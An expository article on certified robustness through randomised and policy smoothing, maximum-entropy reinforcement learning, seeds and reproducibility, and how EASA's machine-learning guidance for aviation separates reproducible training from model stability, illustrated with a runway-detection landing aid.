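Randomised smoothing uses noise to protect a classifier against small changes to its input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$, add random noise $\varepsilon$ to many copies of the input $x$, and let $f$ classify each copy. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most likely answer:

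$$g(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_c \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. If the top answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change to the input smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, this gives $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$.

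If an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the distribution of noisy copies also moves by $d$, but it still overlaps the original distribution. The proof uses this overlap to show that, in the worst case, the probability of the top answer falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. At $d = 0.64$ this is $\Phi(1.28 - 1.28) = 0.5$, a tied vote. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

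The certificate guarantees local stability. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 can change one pixel by about 163 of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about five levels each. The certificate does not cover fog or a new type of camera.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a smoothed ResNet-50 classified 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49%. With $\sigma = 1$, it classified 44% correctly, and they could certify the correct answer within a radius of 3 for 12%. The unsmoothed ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained averaged 75.9% accuracy.

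### From single answers to whole episodes

An attacker who faces an agent over many steps can watch it and save the attack for the moments that matter, such as when the ball in Pong nears the paddle. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) extends smoothing to this setting. At each step, the agent adds one fresh draw of noise to its observation and acts on the result. It does not take a vote over several draws, so the policy that runs is random.

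They give the attacker a budget $B$ for the whole episode, which limits the square root of the summed squares of its changes. If the agent reaches some level of reward with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

An agent that wins 95% of its games is guaranteed to win at least 74% if $B = \sigma$, and at least 36% if $B = 2\sigma$. This guarantee covers the reward, so it still holds if an attack changes the agent's moves while the ball is far away. Earlier methods certified each action separately, and one uncertified step could void their guarantee for the episode.

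Kumar and colleagues computed guarantees from 10,000 episodes each of two control tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car, and two Atari games, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one goal. In Cartpole and one-goal Pong, the guaranteed average reward under any attack exceeded the reward undefended agents earned under one practical attack. For a full game of Pong, which is played to 21 goals, the guarantee was too weak to be useful. Spoiling 21 rounds takes only about $\sqrt{21} \approx 4.6$ times the attack budget for spoiling one, but the noise the agent can tolerate doesn't grow with the length of the game.

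They also made the Atari games partly random, because in a deterministic game an agent could defeat every attack on its observations by memorising a winning sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

Later work has made smoothed agents more practical. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports that earlier smoothed agents earned little reward even without an attack, and that previous tests had overestimated their robustness. Its two training methods raised reward under the strongest attack to 2.52 and 1.80 times that of the best earlier ones.

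A guaranteed average can still hide a wide spread of results. The most recent successor, by Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certifies a score that penalises spread. For a total reward $X$ and a negative number $\beta$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big].$$

With $\beta = -0.6$, an agent that always earns 0.5 scores 0.5, while one that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability scores about 0.43. In a simulated moon landing, Cartpole and a machine-maintenance problem, training agents to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed score, especially against larger attacks, but too much caution lowered it again. The maintenance agents that avoided risk repaired the machine earlier, so a misread level of wear was less likely to change their decision. Li and colleagues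 assume that the attacker alters only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues didn't need this assumption because they proved that the worst case for their own guarantee is an attack of this kind.

### Rewarding randomness during training

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays the agent for varying its actions. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big],$$

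where $r$ is the reward, $H$ is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this protects the policy against some changes in the reward and in how the environment responds to actions.

One of their examples has two options, with rewards 2 and 1. Suppose an adversary who knows the agent's probabilities can lower these rewards by $d_1$ and $d_2$, as long as $e^{d_1} + e^{d_2} \le e$, where a negative value raises the reward. The adversary can take almost a full point off the first option if it raises the second by a lot, and that raise doesn't help an agent that never picks the second option.

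| Policy | Average reward, unchanged | Average reward, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| First option 73% of the time | 1.73 | 1.31 |
| First option 50% of the time | 1.50 | 1.19 |

The middle row shows the policy that maximum-entropy training finds with $\alpha = 1$. It loses 0.27 points if nothing changes and gains 0.31 in the worst case. Choosing completely at random is worse in both cases.

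The theorem covers larger changes in the environment's dynamics when the policy has higher entropy. But to be guaranteed to do well on a given reward under changed dynamics, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic version of that reward, which can be hard to compute. Eysenbach and Levine also found that small values of $\alpha$ did not give this robustness.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to put a peg in a hole, and the researchers then searched for the worst direction to move the hole. The policy from standard training always took the same route, while the maximum-entropy policy used many. Both succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did.

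*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) argues from a toy example, a general construction and experiments that the entropy bonus can also mislead training. Suppose one route is worth 10 points but requires the one correct action out of ten at each of five steps, while another is worth nothing and allows any action. With $\alpha = 1$, the entropy bonus on the worthless route is up to $5 \ln 10 \approx 11.5$, so the agent prefers it. The same preference for routes that allow many actions would be useful near a cliff.

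### Whether the policy has to be random in use

Defenders of identical outputs can reply that much of this robustness doesn't require random outputs. Cohen's smoothed classifier $g$ is a deterministic function, because the probabilities in its definition are fixed numbers and each image has one most likely answer. Randomness enters only because nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them from a sample of noisy copies of the image and abstains if the vote is too close.

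On ImageNet, the program abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000, when the chance of returning an answer other than $g(x)$ was limited to 0.1%. Two runs can therefore differ, mostly in whether they give an answer, and they agree more often with more copies. Certifying a radius took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds per image. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) find in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough with minimal loss. They apply smoothing to models that produce text or robot commands by sorting each response into a category such as harmful or harmless.

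Randomness in training can also make a deterministic policy more robust. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) trained agents with different entropy bonuses, then tested each policy by always taking its most probable action. Larger bonuses generally made these deterministic policies more robust to disturbances, although some agents learned to stand still.

Ahmed (2026) compared the two uses of noise directly in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*. Four simulated robots shared one policy and had to reach their goals on a small grid while an attacker altered what they saw. Ahmed trained the policy against attacks, then trained it further to keep choosing the same action under random noise. After training, each robot simply took its highest-rated action.

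| Training | Success without attack | Average over 21 attack settings | Worst attack setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Against attacks | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Against attacks, then with noise | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |

When Ahmed instead smoothed the policies in use, success without an attack fell to about 65%. A separate attempt to add the noise training by copying a finished policy gave the largest certified radius of all, yet the copy reached only 57.5% without an attack and 0.8% in the worst setting. (The 2.5% for standard training probably exaggerates the benefit. Under a repeated attack that should have been stronger, with the same limit on its changes, the standard policy still succeeded 72.5% of the time and the best one 82.5%.)

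There is also a general reason why randomness in use often adds little. Fixing the seed turns a random policy into a deterministic one, though it may take different actions in the same state at different times. The random policy's expected performance is the average over these deterministic policies, so for any given shift at least one of them performs at least as well. Developers who knew the shift in advance could pick that one.

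Suppose a robot has three equally good routes and one is blocked. If the blockage is equally likely to be on any route, a fixed route fails a third of the time, and so does a random choice. The random choice is better if someone who knows the policy decides which route to block, because the fixed route then always fails. It is also better if the robot can try again but doesn't remember its earlier attempts. The random policy fails five times in a row in only 0.4% of cases, while a fixed policy on the blocked route fails every time. Most distribution shifts don't involve an opponent who responds to the policy, but attacks, fraud and games do.

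### Seeds that investigators can replay and opponents cannot predict

When a policy needs random actions, a log can preserve much of the benefit of identical outputs. If the program records the seed for each match of rock-paper-scissors, a referee can later recompute every throw and confirm that the policy followed its stated probabilities. A developer can replay a failure the same way if the log also includes the policy's version and the observations it received.

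The seed has to stay secret until the match is over, because an opponent who knows it can compute the throws in advance and win every round. It also has to be hard to guess. If the program picks one of 65,536 seeds, each throw the opponent sees rules out about two thirds of the remaining wrong ones. After 12 throws, the expected number of wrong seeds that still fit is about 0.12, so the opponent can usually predict every later throw. Using the same seed in every match is convenient for testing, but it lets the opponent predict the throws even sooner.

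The same weakness affects policy smoothing. An attacker who knows the next noise vector can work out exactly what the underlying policy will receive and attack that policy directly. The theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that the noise is independent of the attack.

Attackers may also tamper with the source of the noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes two attacks on randomised smoothing by someone who can influence the random number generator. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, at their default settings. A developer who runs only these tests could therefore rely on robustness certificates that no longer hold.

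### The same probabilities instead of the same action

These cases support a weaker demand than output reproducibility. A policy has reproducibility in distribution if, given the same input, it assigns the same probabilities to its actions on every run:

$$\pi_{\text{run 1}}(a\mid x) = \pi_{\text{run 2}}(a\mid x) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

This is the property that Joshi and colleagues call distributional reproducibility. The demand also includes a log complete enough to replay any run. The uniform rock-paper-scissors player can meet both requirements, and so can any deterministic policy with output reproducibility. A policy whose probabilities drift with server load is not distributionally reproducible.

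Reproducible action probabilities, like reproducible outputs, don't guarantee stability under shift, and they are harder to check. If the policy reports its probabilities, a tester can compare them directly. Otherwise the tester has to estimate them from repeated runs. If an update raises the probability of a dangerous action from 1% to 2%, the tester needs about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, whereas a deterministic policy needs only one run of each version.

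To replay a language model's output exactly, a developer needs both the seed and slower server software, such as batch-invariant kernels, that computes the same probabilities again. The developer could log the chosen tokens instead, but that records only what the model wrote and doesn't let anyone recompute exactly why. A robot's log needs every sensor reading, because nobody can recreate the same physical conditions exactly. These records take up storage and may contain private information.

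A random policy can be a bad choice even when it is perfectly logged. When the agent observes the full state, the environment is fixed and only average reward matters, some deterministic policy is always among the best, so random actions don't help and can do harm. If a policy takes a dangerous action with probability 0.01 at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Always taking the policy's most likely action avoids this if that action is safe.

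A policy's robustness also depends on where it acts randomly. Eysenbach and Levine tested a navigation task in which the agent had to pass penalised areas, and they later added an obstacle. Standard training produced a policy that always hit the obstacle. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere let the agent sometimes get around it, but also sent the agent into the penalised areas. The maximum-entropy policy varied its path little near those areas and more in open space, where it could do so without penalty. A developer can apply the same principle by letting the policy draw only from actions that would each be acceptable on their own, like the throws in rock-paper-scissors.

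## How European aviation guidance separates reproducibility from stability

In Europe, the developer of a new aircraft system has to show the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that the system is safe before it goes into service. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, with one objective for reproducible training and others for how a trained model responds when its inputs change. The developer has to supply evidence for each objective, so even if the training process is repeatable, the developer must still test the model under changed conditions, such as fog.

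The concept paper is guidance. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives that it can apply to individual projects until formal requirements exist. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and excludes models that keep learning in service. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) states that the agency will at first keep machine learning out of equipment at the two highest assurance levels, which are reserved for the most critical functions.

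One worked example in the concept paper is Daedalean's landing aid for small aircraft. A camera on the aircraft's nose films the ground ahead, and a neural network finds the four corners of the runway in each image. Ordinary software then calculates where the aircraft is relative to the runway and how far it is from the correct glide path, and a display shows the pilot the result. The system is for use only in daylight and good visibility. The network outputs positions rather than actions, but the same definitions of reproducibility and stability apply to it.

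### Why flight software has to be deterministic

Programmers of conventional flight software follow a standard called DO-178C, tracing every requirement to the code that implements it and back. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this tracing assumes determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, which either meets the requirement or doesn't. If an alarm has to sound below 200 feet, one test at 150 feet shows what the program will do at 150 feet every time. If the program sounded the alarm in only 99 of 100 identical descents, a single test would most likely miss the fault.

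EASA defines determinism as identical outputs for identical inputs, which is output reproducibility. A frozen neural network can have this property like any other program. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* concludes that neural networks don't satisfy the standard's assumption, because their behaviour does not follow directly from written requirements. Making outputs reproducible and tracing behaviour to requirements seem to be separate problems. An engineer can make the landing aid's network return the same corners for the same image every time, but no particular weight will implement "find the left-hand corner".

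Coverage checks, which confirm that tests have run every part of the code, also lose their value for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test image can give 100% coverage. They also write that a model will respond consistently to similar inputs. Determinism doesn't guarantee this local stability, and EASA expects developers to verify it.

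Making outputs reproducible on an aircraft can take some effort. EASA warns that graphics processors may have "non-deterministic pipelining" and says they will need separate guidance. The landing aid's test flights used uncertified graphics processors.

### What counts as reproducible training

EASA's learning objective LM-07-SL requires developers who use supervised learning (training on labelled examples) to provide evidence that the training process is reproducible. The annex of definitions has no entry for reproducibility, so readers have to infer its meaning from the evidence EASA expects.

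That evidence concerns two kinds of error. Bias is error from wrong assumptions, such as fitting a straight line to a curve. Variance is error from sensitivity to small changes in the training data. The developer should choose a type of model flexible enough to keep bias low, but not so flexible that high variance makes training hard to reproduce.

For the landing aid, the developers repeated the training several times with altered training data. One method, bootstrapping, draws a new training set of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, so it leaves out about 37% of the examples each time. Another, the jack-knife, leaves out a different small part of the data each time. The developers aimed to show that the resulting networks had similar scores on training and validation data, and that a small change in the data did not harm the chosen network.

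This is closer to replicability than to training reproducibility because the data vary, but it requires only similar scores, not an identical network. A developer who compared policies A and B from the two-feature example this way would find training perfectly reproducible, even though only A still works under the shift.

The result also depends on which data the developer leaves out. Successive images from one landing are nearly alike, so removing single images hardly changes the training data. When Daedalean divided its images between training and testing, it took runways and landings into account so that the test images would not all show runways from the training set. Leaving out whole runways would presumably also be a more demanding test of whether training is reproducible.

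LM-11 requires an analysis of the stability of the learning algorithm, which again concerns training. EASA defines a learning algorithm as stable if the model it produces "does not change a lot" when the training data change. The developer should consider replaced examples, noise and wrong labels, and may also consider random initial weights, which would include the kind of variation between seeds found among the Atari agents.

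The landing aid's evidence for LM-11 is weaker than this. Its developers examined how the network's scores changed during training to rule out problems such as overfitting or large oscillations, but a smooth curve from one run doesn't show what another seed would have produced. The repeated training described under LM-07-SL is better evidence for LM-11.

### Small disturbances and bad weather

LM-12 concerns the trained model. The developer has to verify that it remains stable across its whole operational design domain when inputs fluctuate, for example because of sensor noise. EASA defines stability of the model as

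$$\|x'-x\|<\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x')-f(x)\|<\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the input, $x'$ a slightly altered input and $f$ the model. This is local stability with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. An earlier objective, LM-02, has the developer set acceptable levels in advance, and the disturbances should be representative of the operational design domain.

Suppose the developer requires that camera noise of up to two brightness levels per pixel move no corner by more than one pixel. Whether one pixel is acceptable depends on the software that uses the corners. If a one-pixel error changes the estimated height by 3 metres, the tolerance may be too loose just above the runway (all figures are invented). Daedalean analysed the sensitivity of this second step by measuring how the network's errors affected the estimated position. It also used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that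 most influence the output. Neither method directly tests whether noise moves the corners, but EASA says its examples are not meant to satisfy every objective.

LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. The developer has to test rare conditions inside the operational design domain, such as snow or fog for a camera system, as well as inputs from outside the training distribution and inputs chosen to mislead the model. This objective comes closest to stability under shift, although individual test cases don't show how performance changes when the whole input distribution shifts. EASA considers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, promising for this objective. It notes, however, that they are so far limited to checks around particular inputs.

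For inputs outside the training distribution, the landing aid may need to withhold guidance rather than give accurate guidance. Its monitor switches the outputs off when it detects an unfamiliar input or estimates high uncertainty, so a test in dense fog should check whether the guidance disappears. Suppose the network misplaces the corners in 20% of foggy images and the monitor blocks 95% of those errors. The pilot then receives wrong guidance from 1% of the images. Measuring only the network's accuracy would show the 20% error rate but not the monitor's effect.

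A separate objective, LM-04, requires a bound on the difference between errors during development and errors in operation. It doesn't cover distribution shift, because EASA defines generalisation as performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. Even there, the traditional bounds are weak for large networks. One that EASA quotes limits the difference to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

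where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures the complexity of the type of model, and $\delta$ is now the accepted probability that the bound fails. With $d$ at one million, 100 million examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.23. A developer could then guarantee only that an error rate of 1% in training would stay below about 24% in use. Testing on a large separate data set gives tighter bounds, but for the same distribution.

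EASA's definition of an operational design domain includes the distribution of conditions as well as their range. If a flying school starts using the landing aid mostly in the last hour of daylight, every image may be within the permitted range even though the mix of images no longer matches the declared distribution. Checking images one at a time cannot detect this. In an example, the concept paper suggests recording inputs, or quantities calculated from them, to verify the assumptions about the input distribution.

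### Which check would catch which fault

CM-01 covers configuration management, which means recording exactly which version of everything went into a system. It includes reproducibility, versioning, change control and archiving. For the landing aid, Daedalean tracks everything from the original images to the trained networks, with their sources and checksums (short codes calculated from a file, which almost certainly change if the file does). Someone with these records can find the training data behind a particular network and repeat the process. CM-01 is the objective closest to training reproducibility, but EASA doesn't say the rebuilt network must match the original bit for bit.

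The table applies the objectives to invented faults in the landing aid. The last row uses the IMP objectives, which cover converting the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer.

| Fault | Objective | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a few training images makes the retrained network much less accurate | LM-07-SL, LM-11 | Retrain several times and compare the scores |
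| Ordinary camera noise moves a corner by several pixels | LM-12 | Add noise to the test images |
| Snow covers the runway edges and the network marks a cleared taxiway | LM-13 | Test on images with snow |
| A mechanic installs last year's weights | CM-01 | Compare checksums |
| Converting the network changes its answers | IMP-06 to IMP-10 | Repeat the tests on the converted network |

Some faults could get past all of these checks. Suppose every runway in the training and test data has white stripes at its threshold, and the network has learned to place the corners relative to those stripes. Retraining on altered data gives networks with similar scores, camera noise doesn't move the corners much, and all the versions are in order. If an airport then resurfaces its runway and hasn't yet repainted the stripes, the network puts the corners in the wrong place.

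EASA calls such an input a novelty, meaning that it appears to be inside the operational design domain but would have been outside it if the developer had described the domain with another parameter, here the presence of stripes. A developer who hasn't thought of that parameter is unlikely to test it under LM-13. The saliency maps might help, because the concept paper suggests using them to check whether the network relies on unusual runway markings or nearby objects.

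EASA again treats the two properties separately in another annex, where it answers a list of questions on trustworthy AI that an expert group wrote for the European Commission. For the question about stable and reliable behaviour, EASA refers to the safety assessment and the stability requirements of LM-02. Asked whether low reliability or reproducibility could have critical or damaging consequences, EASA answers "Yes" for the systems covered by the guidance and refers to LM-07-SL for the reproducibility of training. It gives no example of how low reproducibility would cause harm. For the question of when a changed system needs a new safety review, it refers to CM-01.

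### The case for requiring reproducibility

Test results are useful only if they apply to the system that flies. If a developer runs 3,000 independent simulated approaches and none produces misleading guidance, the failure rate for approaches of that kind is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the network and type of computer tested. If the developer retrains the network, or the aircraft's computer rounds numbers differently from the test computer, someone has to show that the result still holds.

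A slight difference can matter near a threshold. If the landing aid hides its guidance whenever its estimated uncertainty exceeds 0.5, it will show the guidance on a test computer that calculates 0.4999 but hide it on an aircraft that calculates 0.5001. EASA therefore has the developer set tolerances for differences between the trained and converted models, then evaluate the converted model's performance, stability and robustness.

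Reproducible outputs also let investigators replay an incident by feeding the recorded images to the same network, to find out whether the network, the software behind it or the display was at fault. This works only if the aircraft recorded the images. Each one has 512 by 512 pixels in three colours, or about 0.79 megabytes, so recording ten a second would take about 28 gigabytes an hour before compression. When storage is short, the concept paper's example allows recording only the outputs, or only the moments when the system is uncertain or disagrees with other sensors. With only the outputs, investigators know what the pilot saw but can't rerun the network to find out why. The replay must also start some time before the incident, because the software combines information from successive images.

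Finally, developers need to trace changes. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that when the computer or development environment changes, the developer has to analyze which objectives to meet again, and that earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically. If an updated landing aid performs worse at one airport, developers can use a complete record to check whether they changed the images, the weights or the software.

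These are three good reasons for frozen weights, reproducible outputs and careful records. A policy that needs random actions could meet much the same need with reproducible action probabilities and a logged seed. None of the reasons requires a second training run to produce the same network, as long as the developer has kept the original.

### Once the network is frozen

Daedalean relies on this distinction. It may train its landing aid on rented cloud computers that it doesn't fully control, so it claims little certification credit for the training environment and does most of the verification on the trained network after conversion. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe this as the preferred approach under the European guidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration will also start with models that no longer change after deployment.

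If verification of the frozen network were complete, LM-07-SL would be hard to justify as a condition for approving that network, because the other networks that the same process could have produced are never flown and their faults can't hurt anyone.

But no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out. EASA suggests dividing the operational design domain into cells and counting the data in each. The landing aid's example lists eight main parameters, including altitude, distance, weather and brightness. Dividing each into ten intervals gives 100 million cells. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) observes that demonstrating completeness becomes a significant engineering problem as the number of dimensions grows.

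To evaluate performance, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of parameters, which is far more manageable than covering every combination. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and if each parameter is divided into ten intervals, there are 2,800 combinations to cover. The tests could still miss a fault that appears only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the aircraft is well off to one side, even if they cover each pair of those conditions.

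The developer can learn something about the gaps by retraining the network several times. If several retrained networks place the corners differently in an untested cell, the developer knows where to test next. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may rely on the white stripes. The evidence for LM-07-SL comes from scores on validation data, so it wouldn't reveal these disagreements unless the developer also compared the networks under unfamiliar conditions.

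Retraining also helps show whether a good test result was luck. Suppose a poor training process has a 5% chance of producing a network that passes the final test by luck. A developer who trains and tests 20 networks has a 64% chance of at least one pass, since $1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. The successful network is frozen and reproducible, but its pass is much weaker evidence than it appears. EASA warns that returning to training after a poor test result may invalidate the test data, so the developer would need a new, independent set. With a record of all the runs, the regulator could see how many attempts preceded the pass.

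How hard LM-07-SL is to meet depends on how strictly the regulator interprets "reproducibility". Showing that ten training runs have similar scores takes about ten times as much computing as one run, which is feasible for a small network but may not be for a very large one. Requiring identical weights would mean controlling the order of every addition during training, and the regulator would still not learn how the network performs in fog or snow. The evidence in the landing example fits the looser interpretation, which seems more sensible for safety.

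### Proposed rules and reinforcement learning

EASA has since moved from guidance towards rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it presents as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among its subjects. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet issued its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. An industry standard, ED-324, is also in development and has a target date of December 2026.

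Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says this issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and knowledge). It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Like Issue 02, it is guidance rather than law, and the proposed amendment is not in force either.

EASA (2026) summarises the framework behind these documents in a four-page paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. Its list of evidence for AI assurance includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control. It also suggests that regulators ask how a developer has verified a model's generalisation and robustness. Neither the list nor the suggested questions include reproducible training, but a summary this short would omit most individual objectives anyway.

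The wording of a reproducibility requirement matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. In supervised learning, a developer can replace 1% of the training images and keep the rest unchanged. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so a different action early in training can change all the data it collects afterwards. Two runs may produce policies that earn similar rewards through quite different actions. Such policies could meet a requirement for similar performance but not one for identical behaviour, and the algorithms that guarantee identical policies need far more data. Before Proposed Issue 03, Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos found no adequate accepted way to certify reinforcement learning for air transport and proposed new requirements suited to it.

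The definition of model stability in Issue 02 would also need attention, because it covers one output at a time. That is reasonable for the landing aid, where the pilot flies the aircraft and a conventional filter keeps errors from building up over successive images. But a learned controller affects its own next input. Like the policy in the one-number example, it could pass such a test and still amplify disturbances once the physics changed. To detect that, a developer would have to disturb the aircraft's state in a simulator and follow the whole flight path under each set of conditions in the operational design domain.
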